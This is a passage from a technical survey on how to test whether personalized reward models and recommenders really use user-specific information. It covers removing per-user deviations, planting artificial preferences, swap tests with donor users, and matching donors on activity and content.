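Data-matched and capacity-matched baselines both require training a second model. If a personalized score is an explicit sum of a shared part and a per-user part, researchers can more simply delete the per-user part from the model they already have and measure how much accuracy drops. Eldagla and colleagues did this with RBD on real people's choices and found no loss. This result is informative only if the procedure would have detected user-specific preferences had they existed, so they also planted artificial ones to check.

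### Splitting each user's weights

RBD starts from the same construction as LoRe, with a basis V that maps the embedding e(x, y) of a prompt and response to K scores. Each user's weights on these scores are the sum of a population vector w̄, which is the same for everyone, and a personal deviation δ_u:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u)

With every δ_u set to zero, the score is e(x, y) · Vw̄ for all users, as in an ordinary population model. Eldagla and colleagues call Vw̄ the population direction and V(w̄ + δ_u) the user's direction. Unlike LoRe's weights, the weights w̄ + δ_u can be negative, so one user can penalize what another rewards.

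Training fits V, w̄ and all the deviations together by minimizing:

−(1/n) Σ log σ(Δ · V(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ (1/N) Σ_u ‖Vδ_u‖²

Here Δ is the embedding of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, n is the number of comparisons and N is the number of users. The sum of logarithms is the Bradley–Terry loss. The λ_pop term penalizes a long population direction, and the λ_δ term penalizes large deviations from it. The two penalties have separate strengths, so researchers can shrink the deviations without also shrinking the population direction.

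The penalties also settle how much of the score counts as shared. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on each user's total direction, so moving something from w̄ into everybody's deviation would leave it unchanged. For given total directions, the penalties are smallest when:

Vw̄ = λ_δ / (λ_δ + λ_pop) × (the average of all users' directions)

Eldagla and colleagues used λ_δ = 10 and λ_pop = 0.01, which makes the population direction 99.9% of the average. Removing the deviations therefore gives everyone almost exactly the average user's scores.

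The versions with and without deviations have the same embeddings, basis, training data, tuning and text format, so only the deviations can cause a difference in accuracy. The comparison is also less noisy than one between two separately trained models. If removing the deviations changes 4% of 9,010 predictions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.2 points, compared with about 0.5 points for two separately trained models that disagree on 20% of the predictions.

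A masked baseline is a model that loses its user information only at test time, while a trained no-user baseline never had it. Masking can be an unfair test of a neural network that reads a user vector, because a vector of zeros may be unlike any input in its training data. RBD avoids this problem because a deviation of zero means the average user. But masking can't show whether the deviations helped during training, for example by absorbing unusual judgements that would otherwise have distorted the population direction. That benefit would remain after the deviations were removed, and it wouldn't be personalization, because it would improve predictions even for users the model has never seen.

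Models that combine a shared preference with individual deviations predate personalized language models. In *From Social to Individuals*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) fitted such a model to pairwise comparisons, assuming that most people share a common ranking and a few depart from it strongly. Their procedure starts from the common ranking and gradually adds individual deviations, usually the largest first. On film ratings grouped by occupation, farmers, tradespeople and artists departed most from the common preference, and homemakers, writers and the self-employed departed least. Xu and colleagues also gave each annotator a separate term for the habit of clicking on one side of the screen regardless of content, which could otherwise be mistaken for a preference.

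### What removing the deviations cost

For Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 people who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons in English (median 225). On held-out comparisons, RBD was 3.0 points more accurate than the pretrained reward model, which scored 64.0%. Setting all the deviations to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across basis sizes and random seeds.

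That change is about six of the 9,010 held-out comparisons. Essentially all of the improvement over the pretrained model came from the population direction, which contains no information about individual users. Even if the true contribution of the per-user deviations were two standard deviations above the estimate, it would be about 0.45 points, or 15% of the gain.

The penalty on the deviations might explain this result, since a strong enough penalty makes every user's direction almost identical. The fitted user directions did closely resemble the population direction, and the chosen value, λ_δ = 10, was the largest in the original search by Eldagla and colleagues. They therefore repeated the experiment with nine values from 0 to 16, and the deviations made no measurable contribution at any of them. With no penalty, the contribution was −0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.24.

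The run without a penalty is a weaker check than the run with λ_δ = 1. With λ_δ = 0, the formula above implies that the whole score would go into the deviations if training reached its exact minimum, so the split depends on where training started and when it stopped. The run with λ_δ = 1 penalizes deviations a tenth as much as the main experiment does, and the population direction is still 99% of the average.

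The figure of −0.07 points also includes runs with a single basis direction, where personalization could hardly have appeared. With K = 1, every user's direction is a multiple of the same vector, and pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the multiple. The model can therefore give a user only the population's predictions or their exact opposites. It reversed them for 13 of 1,000 fitted users across five seeds. The larger bases, with 5 to 20 directions, allow subtler differences between users.

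Another possible explanation is a shortage of data. Eldagla and colleagues looked separately at the 141 people with at least 200 comparisons and the 37 with at least 250, and found no benefit in either group. About 60% of each user's comparisons went into training, so a typical user had around 135 for estimating eight weights. This makes a simple shortage unlikely, but people with 250 comparisons have only slightly more data than the median user, so the check can't show what would happen with thousands of comparisons per person.

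Research on text classification suggests the same. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict how individual annotators will label a text. The models were more accurate for annotators who agreed with other people, but not significantly more accurate for annotators who had provided more labels.

Eldagla and colleagues then tried a setting that should favor personalization. They trained the model on 140 users, held the basis and population vector fixed, and learned only a deviation for each of 60 new users. They fitted each deviation to just one person's choices, without learning any shared structure at the same time. The table gives averages over three seeds.

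| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction alone | With a fitted deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to the new users never helped. With 5 or 10 comparisons, the deviation mostly fitted noise. The population direction alone was 2.9 points more accurate than the pretrained model on these 60 people, nearly the same as its advantage on people it had trained on. Any improvement the deviations made to the population direction during training therefore also benefited new users. This test is limited because the deviations can only use directions already in the basis. If new users differ from one another in some other way, the test can't detect it, even with 50 comparisons.

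The last check compared predictions from three directions: one fitted to the user, one fitted to a random other user and one fitted to the whole population. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, the user's own direction was about as accurate as the other user's. This near-zero swap gap suggests that the predictions barely depended on whose direction the model used.

PRISM is the weaker evidence of the two datasets. Its 1,029 users supplied a median of 15 held-out comparisons each, and Eldagla and colleagues estimate that it has about a tenth as much data per user as Community Alignment. The population direction still outperformed the pretrained model, 63.3% to 59.0%. Learning what people like in general requires much less data from each person than learning how that person differs.

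### Planting a preference to test the method

To check that RBD could have found user-specific preferences, Eldagla and colleagues first created 60 artificial users, each of whom liked some of ten concepts, stylistic or otherwise, and disliked others. For each of 60 prompts, a language model wrote 20 responses, one high and one low on each concept, and all the users judged responses from this common pool. If each user had instead judged responses written to suit that user, a population model could have succeeded by learning to recognize responses written to suit someone.

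The users' choices followed fixed formulas, and the researchers dropped pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent. They also kept all responses to a prompt on the same side of the train-test split, so the model couldn't memorize which response usually won. These are the users mentioned earlier, whose swap gap averaged 40 points, compared with about zero on the real data. RBD can therefore detect users with strong, consistent and conflicting tastes.

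These artificial users were probably easier to model than the ten concepts suggest. With only one basis direction, RBD predicted 89.0% of choices by either following or reversing a single ranking, so the 60 users must largely have fallen into two groups with opposite preferences. LoRe can't reverse a ranking because its weights can't be negative, and it scored 50.9% with one direction but 88.8% with two. RBD was much worse at telling individuals apart than at predicting their choices. In a related test, it matched only about half of the artificial users to their own planted direction rather than another user's.

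The second test used real response pairs from PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues chose a direction in the embedding space and removed the component along it from each pair's difference. They then divided the users into two groups and added a new component along that direction, pointing one way for one group and the opposite way for the other. Each user had 15 comparisons, as in PRISM. The table shows the results for a randomly chosen direction. Strength is the size of the added component relative to the median length of the real differences.

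| Planted strength | Fitted model | User's own direction | One direction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 87.7% | 57.3% |
| 4.0 | 82.6% | 89.8% | 53.2% |

Directions for confidence and fluency gave almost the same results, so fifteen comparisons per user are enough to detect some kinds of individual preference. This answers the simplest objection to the PRISM result.

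But the planted preference was very strong. At a strength of 0.5, it makes up about a fifth of the squared length of a typical difference between two responses, compared with an average of about 0.02% for an arbitrary direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. The preference also had no noise, so anyone who knew a user's group could have predicted all of that user's choices. Making the preference eight times stronger didn't improve the fitted model, which suggests that 0.5 was already well above what the method needs. The experiment included no strengths between 0 and 0.5, so it doesn't show how weak a preference RBD can detect.

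Zheng and colleagues used a more gradual test in their audit of recommenders with personal content weights. For each user, they randomly picked one kind of content, such as images or text, and amplified its score at four strengths. They then checked whether they could identify the chosen kind from the learned weights. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Dataset | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.5 | Strength 0.75 | Strength 1.0 |
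|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua ShortVideo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| KuaiRand-27K | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| MicroLens-100K | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Amazon-Baby | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

Detection improved steadily with the strength of the preference on all four datasets. Testing a range of strengths is more informative than testing a single strong signal because it shows roughly where the method begins to fail. The weakest preference was undetectable on MicroLens and nearly so on Amazon-Baby, but clearly detectable on KuaiRand, so a calibration on one dataset doesn't carry over to another.

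Zheng and colleagues conclude that personal weights brought no benefit in their audit because there was no user-specific signal to find. Their test supports this for preferences as strong as the ones they recovered, but it could have missed weaker ones. They also ran the test with only one random seed and one of the six weighting methods. They measured how well the weights revealed the planted preference and how large the swap gap became, but their main negative result concerns the utility gap. A planted preference is most useful when researchers test for it with the same measure that showed no effect. Eldagla and colleagues did this by comparing users' own directions with one direction for everyone.

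### Preferences that could still escape

Both of RBD's tests place the preference directly in the embedding. The artificial users' tastes are formulas applied to the embedding, and the PRISM test adds a component to it. Neither test can show whether the embedding represents the things that real people disagree about. The embedding comes from the last layer of a reward model trained to predict what people generally prefer, and that training gives little incentive to keep details that please some people and annoy others equally. If a user's taste depends on details missing from the embedding, or isn't a linear function of it, RBD can't recover that taste however much data it has. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover with this embedding, this kind of model and the available data.

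A harder test would plant the preference in the judgements before computing any embeddings. Researchers could choose a property of the text, such as whether a response recommends a course of action. For a fraction f of each user's comparisons, they would replace the recorded choice with one based on this property, with half the users favoring it and half opposing it. A population model can be right about only half of the altered choices. If the personalized model gets a fraction a of them right and the other predictions stay the same, then:

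Utility gap = f × (a − 0.5)

With f = 10% and a = 90%, the gap would be 4 points, which the Community Alignment experiment would almost certainly have detected. With f = 1% and the same a, it would be 0.4 points, about two standard deviations in that experiment. But a would probably fall close to 50% when f = 1%, because a user with 135 training comparisons would have only one or two altered choices for the personalized model to learn from, compared with 13 or 14 when f = 10%. The weakest detectable preference may therefore depend more on how many relevant choices each person makes than on the size of the test set.

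Some evidence suggests that a different method can find more. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) describes a language model judge that reads examples of an evaluator's past judgements in its prompt, instead of fitting weights to a fixed embedding. The judge predicted more accurately with examples from the right evaluator than with the same number from other evaluators, for 20 of 21 evaluators on helpfulness and 15 of 21 on harmlessness. The advantage was negligible with one example and grew with more, as expected if the judge were picking up individual standards. But this is a swap gap on different data, and part of it may be harm done by the wrong evaluator's examples. It shows that predictions can depend on the individual, but not how much a strong population model would gain from personalization.

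Pairwise accuracy also misses some real differences between people. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied how PRISM participants used the rating scale, with a simple model of each person's ratings:

rating = α_u × r(x, y) + β_u + noise

The offset β_u is higher for generous raters, and the slope α_u is larger for people who spread their ratings widely. Fitting both to each person, while pulling uncertain estimates towards the population average, reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6%, or by 5.9% when tested on whole conversations left out of the fitting. Pairwise accuracy stayed at exactly 68.34%, because the offset cancels out when two responses are compared and a positive slope can't change which one scores higher.

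Raters in PRISM therefore differ in ways that a model can learn from a few observations. Raj needed about five ratings per person to improve on the population's offset and slope when estimates were pulled towards the average, and about 20 when they weren't. Knowing that someone is a harsh rater helps predict how satisfied that person will be, but it doesn't help a system choose between two answers.

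A few users could also benefit even if the average gain is zero. In the simulations by Dong and colleagues, three of eight users accounted for most of the gain from personalization, and a minority with unusual tastes might gain in the same way in real data. Finding them requires many test comparisons per person, because with only 15, the standard error of one user's accuracy is about 12 points. Romanova and colleagues tried to measure the effect of user histories separately for 323 users in their news categorization task, with five test items each. The effect was about as concentrated among users as it would have been if they had assigned the items to users at random, and they concluded that the individual estimates were mostly noise.

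### A recommender that depended heavily on its users

Removing the per-user part can also have a large effect. The clearest example comes from product recommendation, so it applies to reward models only by analogy. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studies SASRec, a model that scores every product in a catalog by how likely a customer is to choose it next, given the customer's earlier purchases or reviews. The paper splits each score into the product's average over 4,000 sampled customer histories and a remainder specific to the customer. Ranking products by the average alone gives every customer the same list.

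The hit rate is the share of customers whose actual next product appears among the top ten. The size of the catalog determines the figures for ten random products.

| | Amazon Beauty | Amazon Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the catalog | 7,819 | 10,052 |
| Ten random products | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Same ranking for everyone | 1.30% | 1.93% |
| Personalized ranking | 6.95% | 3.81% |

Without the customer-specific part, the hit rate fell by 81% on Beauty and 49% on Sports. The same operation had cost RBD nothing measurable.

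Much of the contrast probably comes from the information available to the shared part of each model. A reward model sees the user's prompt, which shows what the person currently wants, and both responses try to provide it. A recommender has no prompt, so the purchase history has to indicate that one customer is looking for shampoo and another for nail polish. Removing that history is more like removing the prompt from a reward model's input than removing its per-user term. Part of what SASRec loses may therefore be information about the customer's current needs rather than lasting taste. The recommender also has many more options to choose from. One list of ten products can't suit thousands of customers with different needs, whereas a population model choosing between two responses would be right 50% of the time by chance.

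The shared ranking may also be weaker than the best single list. Li and colleagues averaged a personalized model's scores, which makes the ranking a masked baseline, and didn't train a separate model to find the best list. An average score can be a poor guide to total demand, because SASRec's probabilities grow exponentially with its scores. Suppose one product scores 0 for everyone, while another scores 5 for a tenth of customers and −2 for the rest. The second has the lower average, −1.3, but would sell about 15 times as often, other things being equal. The averages on Beauty were also only loosely related to how often customers had chosen each product, explaining 38% of the variation in popularity (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 67% on Sports. A list of bestsellers might have reduced the gap, especially on Beauty.

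The result also depends on how much user information the control removes. Li and colleagues removed everything that distinguished one customer from another. In the audit by Zheng and colleagues, the baseline used the same content weights for everyone but kept a learned vector for each user that captured which videos or products that user tended to choose. Replacing the personal content weights with shared ones reduced performance little or not at all, because most of the personalization remained. A recommender can therefore depend heavily on user information and still gain nothing from one personalized component.

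Li and colleagues also used SASRec's scores as rewards for training a language model to recommend products, which is closer to how developers use reward models. On Beauty, the language model had a hit rate of 8.5% before this training. After training on the full scores, the hit rate was 8.4%, and 837 different products came first in at least one customer's list. Training on the product averages alone lowered the hit rate to 3.2% and the number of different first choices to 32. Training on the customer-specific part alone gave a hit rate of 8.1% and 1,830 different first choices. The averages lowered the hit rate much less when the language model represented each product with one token instead of a sequence of tokens based on its description. In that case, the hit rate was 8.2% after training on the averages and 8.9% after training on the full scores.

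## Giving the model the wrong user at test time

A swap test gives the trained model another user's conditioning. It changes only the input, so it also works on the many personalized reward models that have no separate per-user term to delete. Examples are a judge that reads a user's past comparisons and a network that takes a user vector as one of its inputs, both of which mix the user information with everything else.

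Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, describe the general form of the test. They take a fixed model, switch the values of one input between pairs of observations, and divide the loss after the switch by the original loss. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on that input. In the invented example from earlier, a swap lowers accuracy from 66.5% to 63.0%, so the error rises from 33.5% to 37.0% and the ratio is 1.10. Papers on personalization usually report the difference instead, which in this example is a swap gap of 3.5 points.

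### The procedure

1. Train the personalized model as usual and freeze it.
2. Assign each user a donor, using a permutation of the users that leaves nobody in place.
3. Score the held-out comparisons again with the same prompts and responses, but with the donor's conditioning instead of the user's.
4. Repeat with several permutations and average the accuracies.

If S(π) is the accuracy under permutation π and there are M permutations:

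Swap gap = A − (1/M) Σ S(π)

A permutation uses each person's vector or history exactly once, so the model gets the same collection as before, but matched to different people. With independent draws, the vectors or histories of a few unusual users could be used several times by chance.

Moving every user matters mainly in small groups. A random permutation leaves one user in place on average, regardless of the number of users. This shrinks the measured gap by 0.1% with 1,000 users, but by an eighth with eight simulated users. Romanova and colleagues draw random permutations until one moves everybody. About 37% of permutations do, so this usually takes two or three attempts.

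They then used the same donors for every training run, whereas Zheng and colleagues averaged five permutations for each trained model. When Zheng and colleagues also tried 20 permutations on one dataset, the swap gaps changed by at most 0.11 points. The gap's standard deviation across permutations was 0.17 to 0.38 points, depending on the model. A single permutation could therefore hide a small effect or produce a spurious one, while the average of five has a standard deviation below 0.2 points.

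In datasets where several people judged the same prompts, such as Community Alignment, a donor's history may contain the comparison under test, along with the donor's choice. The model could copy that choice, which would be right whenever the donor and the user agree, so researchers should remove such comparisons from the donor's history.

### What to swap

In a model like LoRe, swapping users means exchanging their weights. If an identifier only looks up a vector, exchanging identifiers is the same as exchanging vectors. For a judge that reads text, swapping users means exchanging their histories or written personas.

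When a model receives several kinds of information about the user, the test should swap all of them together. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) gives a language model a written summary of the user's past posts and a small set of weights trained for that user, and its swap test replaces both. If only the summary had been replaced, the model would have received information about two different people at once, which never happens in training, and some of its errors might have come from the contradiction.

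Swapping in another user's comparison history changes the questions, the responses and the choices all at once. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the choices. They trained reward models that read a user's past comparisons in the prompt, then reversed the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on selected comparisons. The altered history described someone with the opposite preferences, but on average only 14% of the models' correct predictions changed.

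The models did use the histories. On one dataset, adding them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% for a Qwen model and from 50% to almost 100% for a Llama model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before. Such a model could lose accuracy with a donor's history even if it had learned very little about the user's taste. The 14% alone doesn't prove failure, because a good model should keep predicting responses that are better for everyone. But together with the large effect of adding histories, it suggests that much of what the models used was something other than the recorded choices.

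### Donors with similar activity

A user's vector can depend on both their taste and how much data they supplied. Zheng and colleagues therefore divided users into ten equal groups by activity and chose each donor from the user's own group.

*On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering* (2025) explains how this dependence arises for the items in a recommender system. Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks every vector slightly at each training step. Steps that involve an item lengthen its vector again, and popular items are involved in more steps, so the length of an item's vector comes to encode its popularity. User vectors trained in the same way could encode how active each user is, though the paper shows the effect only for items.

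Reward models can have a similar problem. The model of Eldagla and colleagues sums the loss over comparisons but penalizes each user's deviation from the population average only once. It can therefore learn a larger deviation for a user with 300 comparisons than for a user with the same taste and 15 comparisons.

The amount of data a donor has affects the swap gap. Suppose the shared part of the score favors response a over response b by 1.2 points. A very active user's per-user term might favor b by 1.5, which reverses the prediction, while a less active user's term might favor b by only 0.3, which doesn't. If active users mostly receive donors with little data, the swapped model will behave almost like a population model, and if inactive users receive donors with a lot of data, the swap will reverse many of their predictions. Matching donors to users by activity keeps the per-user terms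 about as large as they were before the swap.

With histories, the equivalent is to replace the user's past comparisons with the same number from the donor. Otherwise the swap also changes the prompt's length and the number of solved examples in it.

Swapping within activity groups is a simple form of conditional permutation, which Hooker and Mentch recommend as one alternative to free shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues developed a finer version for tables of numbers. It predicts an input from the others and shuffles only the part the prediction doesn't explain. When they tried it on two inputs with a correlation of 0.95, the shuffled points stayed among the real ones, while free shuffling produced points far from any real data.

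Matching users by activity also leaves fewer possible donors for each user. One of the datasets in the audit by Zheng and colleagues has 27,285 users, so each activity group contains about 2,700. The 200 Community Alignment users studied by Eldagla and colleagues would form groups of 20, and an ordinary random permutation within each group would assign about 5% of users to themselves. Users also differ in more than activity, and equally active donors may still ask about entirely different subjects.

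### Why relabelling users before training tests nothing

As noted earlier, exchanging user labels one for one before training changes nothing, so it can't replace a swap at test time. It might seem fairer only because the model would never be given an unfamiliar combination of user and prompt.

Suppose all of Ana's comparisons go under Ben's label, Ben's go under Carla's, and Carla's go under Ana's. The model learns Ana's taste under Ben's label. At test time, Ana's comparisons have Ben's label too, so the model looks up the right vector. In symbols, let w_u be the weights that minimize the training loss with the original labels, and let π(u) be user u's new label. Setting

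w′_π(u) = w_u

gives exactly the same loss with the new labels, and every prediction stays the same. Zheng and colleagues shuffle only after training for this reason. Training on the new labels and testing on the old ones would be informative, but it amounts to an ordinary test-time swap with an extra training run.

The argument is less exact for histories, which have content of their own. Romanova and colleagues trained a news-sorting model on histories borrowed from other people. When they gave it the users' own histories instead, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.1%, so a swap test would have shown a gap of 2.8 points in favor of the wrong person's history. Part of any swap gap may come from replacing the conditioning that the model was trained with, regardless of whose it was.

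### An audit of personal weights in recommenders

The audit by Zheng and colleagues shows how different the swap gap and the utility gap can be. It studies recommender systems, so it applies to reward models by analogy. The theory behind personal content weights is that one person chooses videos by the pictures and another by the caption. The score of item i for user u is:

score(u, i) = p_u · q_i + b_i + Σ_m w_u,m × s_m(u, i)

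Here p_u and q_i are learned 64-number vectors for the user and the item, and their product captures what the user tends to watch. The term b_i is the same for every user. Each s_m is a score from one kind of content, and w_u,m is the weight the system gives that score for this user. The baseline keeps each user's p_u but learns one set of content weights for all users.

Zheng and colleagues tested six ways of setting personal weights in this same system, each on three datasets of short videos with 4,099 to 100,000 users. They trained every version with five random seeds. All six started from equal weights, so any differences between users arose in training.

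The global weights were enough to make the content useful. Compared with a system that ignored content, they raised pairwise accuracy by 1.9 points on Tsinghua ShortVideo, 3.6 on KuaiRand-27K and 3.5 on MicroLens-100K. Personalizing the weights brought no consistent improvement. Across six mechanisms, three datasets and three measures, the global weights did better in 46 of 54 comparisons, and the largest gain from personal weights was 0.9 points. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the audit on Amazon's baby products, the global weights did better in all 18 comparisons.

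On KuaiRand, the least active tenth of users did significantly worse with personal weights than with global weights under four of the six mechanisms. These users have short histories, so the system knows least about their viewing habits.

The swap test results look very different. The table shows pairwise accuracy on KuaiRand, in percentage points. The last column is the swap gap divided by the 3.6-point gain from content.

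| Mechanism | How it sets a user's weights | Utility gap | Swap gap | Share of content gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free table | Learns each weight directly | −0.44 | 0.13 | 3.5% |
| Attention | Computes them from p_u | −0.69 | 4.64 | 128% |
| Meta-weight network | Computes them from p_u with a small network | 0.29 | 3.15 | 87% |
| Low-rank | Computes them from eight separate numbers per user | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.9% |
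| Attention, separate vector | Computes them from a vector used for nothing else | −0.50 | 0.02 | 0.6% |
| Meta-weight, separate vector | Computes them from a vector used for nothing else | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The attention mechanism lost 4.64 points when users received one another's weights, more than the benefit of using content. It looks like the most personalized of the six by the swap gap alone, but it was also the least accurate. It scored 0.69 points below the global weights even when users had their own weights, and swapping them widened that deficit to 5.33 points, which put it 1.7 points below the system that ignored content.

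### Why the wrong weights did so much damage

The two mechanisms with large swap gaps both compute the content weights from p_u, the vector that also predicts what a user will watch. Zheng and colleagues attribute the large gaps to this double use.

Training adjusts p_u mainly to predict viewing habits. Because the content weights are also computed from p_u, they vary with those habits, whether or not the user cares more about pictures than captions. The system adds the content scores to the viewing score, so training fits the two jointly. A swap keeps the user's own p_u in the viewing score but takes the content weights from the donor. The two scores are no longer fitted to each other, so accuracy falls even though the user's own weights were no better than global ones.

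To test this explanation, Zheng and colleagues gave each mechanism a separate vector for computing the weights. The next table shows the swap gap as a share of the content gain.

| | Tsinghua ShortVideo | KuaiRand-27K | MicroLens-100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, shared vector | 63% | 128% | 37% |
| Attention, separate vector | 23% | 0.6% | 25% |
| Meta-weight, shared vector | 56% | 87% | 26% |
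| Meta-weight, separate vector | 36% | 0.2% | 10% |

With separate vectors, the swap gap almost disappeared on KuaiRand, while the utility gap changed by at most 0.2 points. The shared vector therefore explains nearly all of the swap gap on that dataset. On the other two datasets, separate vectors removed only a third to two thirds of the swap gap. Something else must contribute, because the low-rank mechanism, which never reads p_u, also had swap gaps of 35% on Tsinghua ShortVideo and 22% on MicroLens. Possibly the rest of the system adapts to personal weights wherever they come from.

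The KuaiRand result may also have a simpler explanation. A separate vector starts close to zero and learns only through the content weights, so the weights may have stayed nearly the same for everyone, and swapping them between users would then make little difference. Under either explanation, the system did about as well without the strong dependence on p_u.

On Amazon's baby products, no swap gap exceeded 4% of the content gain. Zheng and colleagues suggest that p_u contained little information there, because users had only about 15 interactions each.

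On KuaiRand, the meta-weight network with a separate vector shows the opposite pattern: a small but statistically significant utility gap of 0.26 points and almost no swap gap. Since another user's weights worked about equally well, knowing the user can't explain the gain. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the mechanism's extra capacity.

### The same problem in a reward model

Eldagla and colleagues point out that in reward models like LoRe, each user's vector is a single set of weights that mixes what the whole population wants with what the individual wants. Swapping in another user's vector therefore replaces both.

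Suppose that half of a reward model's users ask about programming and half about travel, and that everyone agrees a good programming answer has working code and a good travel answer has practical detail. A vector fitted to a programmer's comparisons will give more weight to correctness, and one fitted to a traveller's will give more weight to detail. Say the model is right 70% of the time with a vector from the user's own half and 58% with one from the other half. A random donor is equally likely to come from either half, so accuracy after a swap is 64%.

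The swap gap is 6 points, although no two users disagree. A population model that reads the prompt could learn both standards and also reach 70%, so the utility gap would be zero. The user vectors contain knowledge about general quality, but each contains only the part that its user's questions required.

One remedy is to model general quality separately from personal preferences. RBD does this with a population term, so swapping users changes only the personal deviations. But if the shared part of a model can't represent the standards for both programming and travel, the deviations may still capture the difference between them. The comparison with a strong population model is therefore still necessary.

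### What to report with a swap gap

A positive swap gap shows that the model's accuracy depends on which user's conditioning it receives, but not that the conditioning helps or that the model uses it to represent taste.

A precisely measured gap close to zero means any gain doesn't depend on having the right user, but the reason can be unclear. Romanova and colleagues swapped users on four other LaMP tasks and found almost no effect. In choosing citations, for example, their model was right 67.1% of the time with the user's own history, 67.0% with a random user's and 67.6% with none. They couldn't tell whether the tasks contain little personal information or whether their method, which compresses each history into eight vectors, fails to use it.

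Accuracy can also stay the same while individual predictions change. If a swap reverses 10% of predictions and half of those become correct, the swap gap is zero even though the model responds to the user. Reporting the share of changed predictions would reveal this.

Zheng and colleagues propose that papers report both the swap gap and the utility gap. A claim of useful personalization would need a utility gap significantly above zero on at least two independent datasets. Researchers would also plant an artificial preference before trusting a negative result. They warn that a positive swap gap is so easy to obtain that, if it were enough for publication, each paper would encourage other researchers to rely on the same weak evidence.

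*Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule during training. Its system selects items from a user's history for the prompt of a language model that classifies or writes text. The system gets credit for user-specific information only if the complete selection improves on an empty one, so a harmful selection can't earn that credit merely because other users' items would do more harm. The empty selection is easier to beat than a population model, though, because the language model hasn't been trained on the task.

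Requiring two datasets protects against chance findings when researchers test many mechanisms and measures. It matters less to a developer who wants to personalize a single product and can test on that product's users. Zheng and colleagues calculated statistical significance from differences between five training runs on the same users and test data, so it indicates whether a result would recur with another random seed, but not with other users. Romanova and colleagues resampled both training runs and users, which is more appropriate for reward models tested on a few hundred people.

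For the audit, Zheng and colleagues wrote their own versions of the six mechanisms instead of running the original code, so that the data, training and evaluation would be the same for all six. But the published systems have other components and their own tuning, and personal weights might be more useful in those systems. The audit therefore can't show that their reported gains were spurious.

The objection has less force against the conclusion about swap tests. A single model with a large swap gap and no benefit proves that a swap gap doesn't imply a benefit, even if the model doesn't faithfully copy a published system. Zheng and colleagues also repeated part of the audit on Tsinghua ShortVideo with a different underlying recommender, LightGCN, which builds its vectors from a graph of users and items. The attention and meta-weight mechanisms scored 0.4 and 0.5 points below the global weights,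 with swap gaps of about 0.8 points each. This check used only three seeds, and for each mechanism, either the difference from the global weights or the swap gap was not statistically significant, or neither was.

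## Swapping in a user with similar content

A random donor usually differs from the user in subject matter as well as taste. Suppose a model uses a political journalist's earlier articles to help categorize a new one, and a swap replaces them with a food writer's articles. The model may then wrongly favor the food category, although another political journalist's articles might have worked just as well as the originals. Researchers can separate the effects of subject matter and taste by choosing donors whose histories resemble the user's and checking how much of the swap gap remains. They have mostly done this in text classification, writing tasks and recommendation, so the results apply to reward models by analogy.

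A mismatch in content can produce a gap even if the swapped input is irrelevant. In another of their simulations, Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on data in which the outcome depended on one input but not on a second, strongly correlated one. Shuffling the second input created unfamiliar combinations. The forests' predictions for these varied with both inputs, so the irrelevant input looked important. Donors with similar content keep the combinations plausible. Borgonovo and colleagues found that shuffles restricted in this way were much better at identifying which inputs matter.

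### How to build a donor with similar content

The most detailed test is the news study by Romanova and colleagues, which found the random swap gap of 10.1 points and the utility gap of 2.3 points reported earlier. Their model sorts 1,605 articles by 323 users into 15 categories, and each user's history is six other articles. They trained the model three times with different random seeds, then froze it and changed only the history.

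To measure similarity, they used an embedding model to turn each article into a vector and averaged the six vectors in each history. The similarity of two histories is the cosine of the angle between their averages, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. They then built four kinds of replacement:

- A random user's history. The average similarity to the user's own history is 0.834, which is high because all the histories consist of news articles.
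- A similar user's history. An algorithm assigns donors to all users at once, making the total similarity as high as possible while using each history only once. The average similarity is 0.900.
- A composite of other users' articles. The procedure finds the 400 articles closest to the user's average and picks six of them one at a time, always adding the article that brings the composite's average closest to the user's. The similarity rises to 0.948.
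- A composite that also matches the categories. Each article must have the same category as the one it replaces. The similarity is 0.941, and a typical composite contains articles from five or six people.

The table shows how well the model did with each history. It also includes two conditions without any history, which the next subsection compares.

| History | Accuracy | Lead of the right history, in points |
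|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | |
| Composite matched on categories | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| Composite | 78.2% | 1.2 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, masked at test time | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

The same model therefore appears to gain between 0.9 and 10.1 points from the right history, depending on the comparison. More than 90% of the gap seen with a random swap disappears when the replacement history covers the same subjects in the same proportions.

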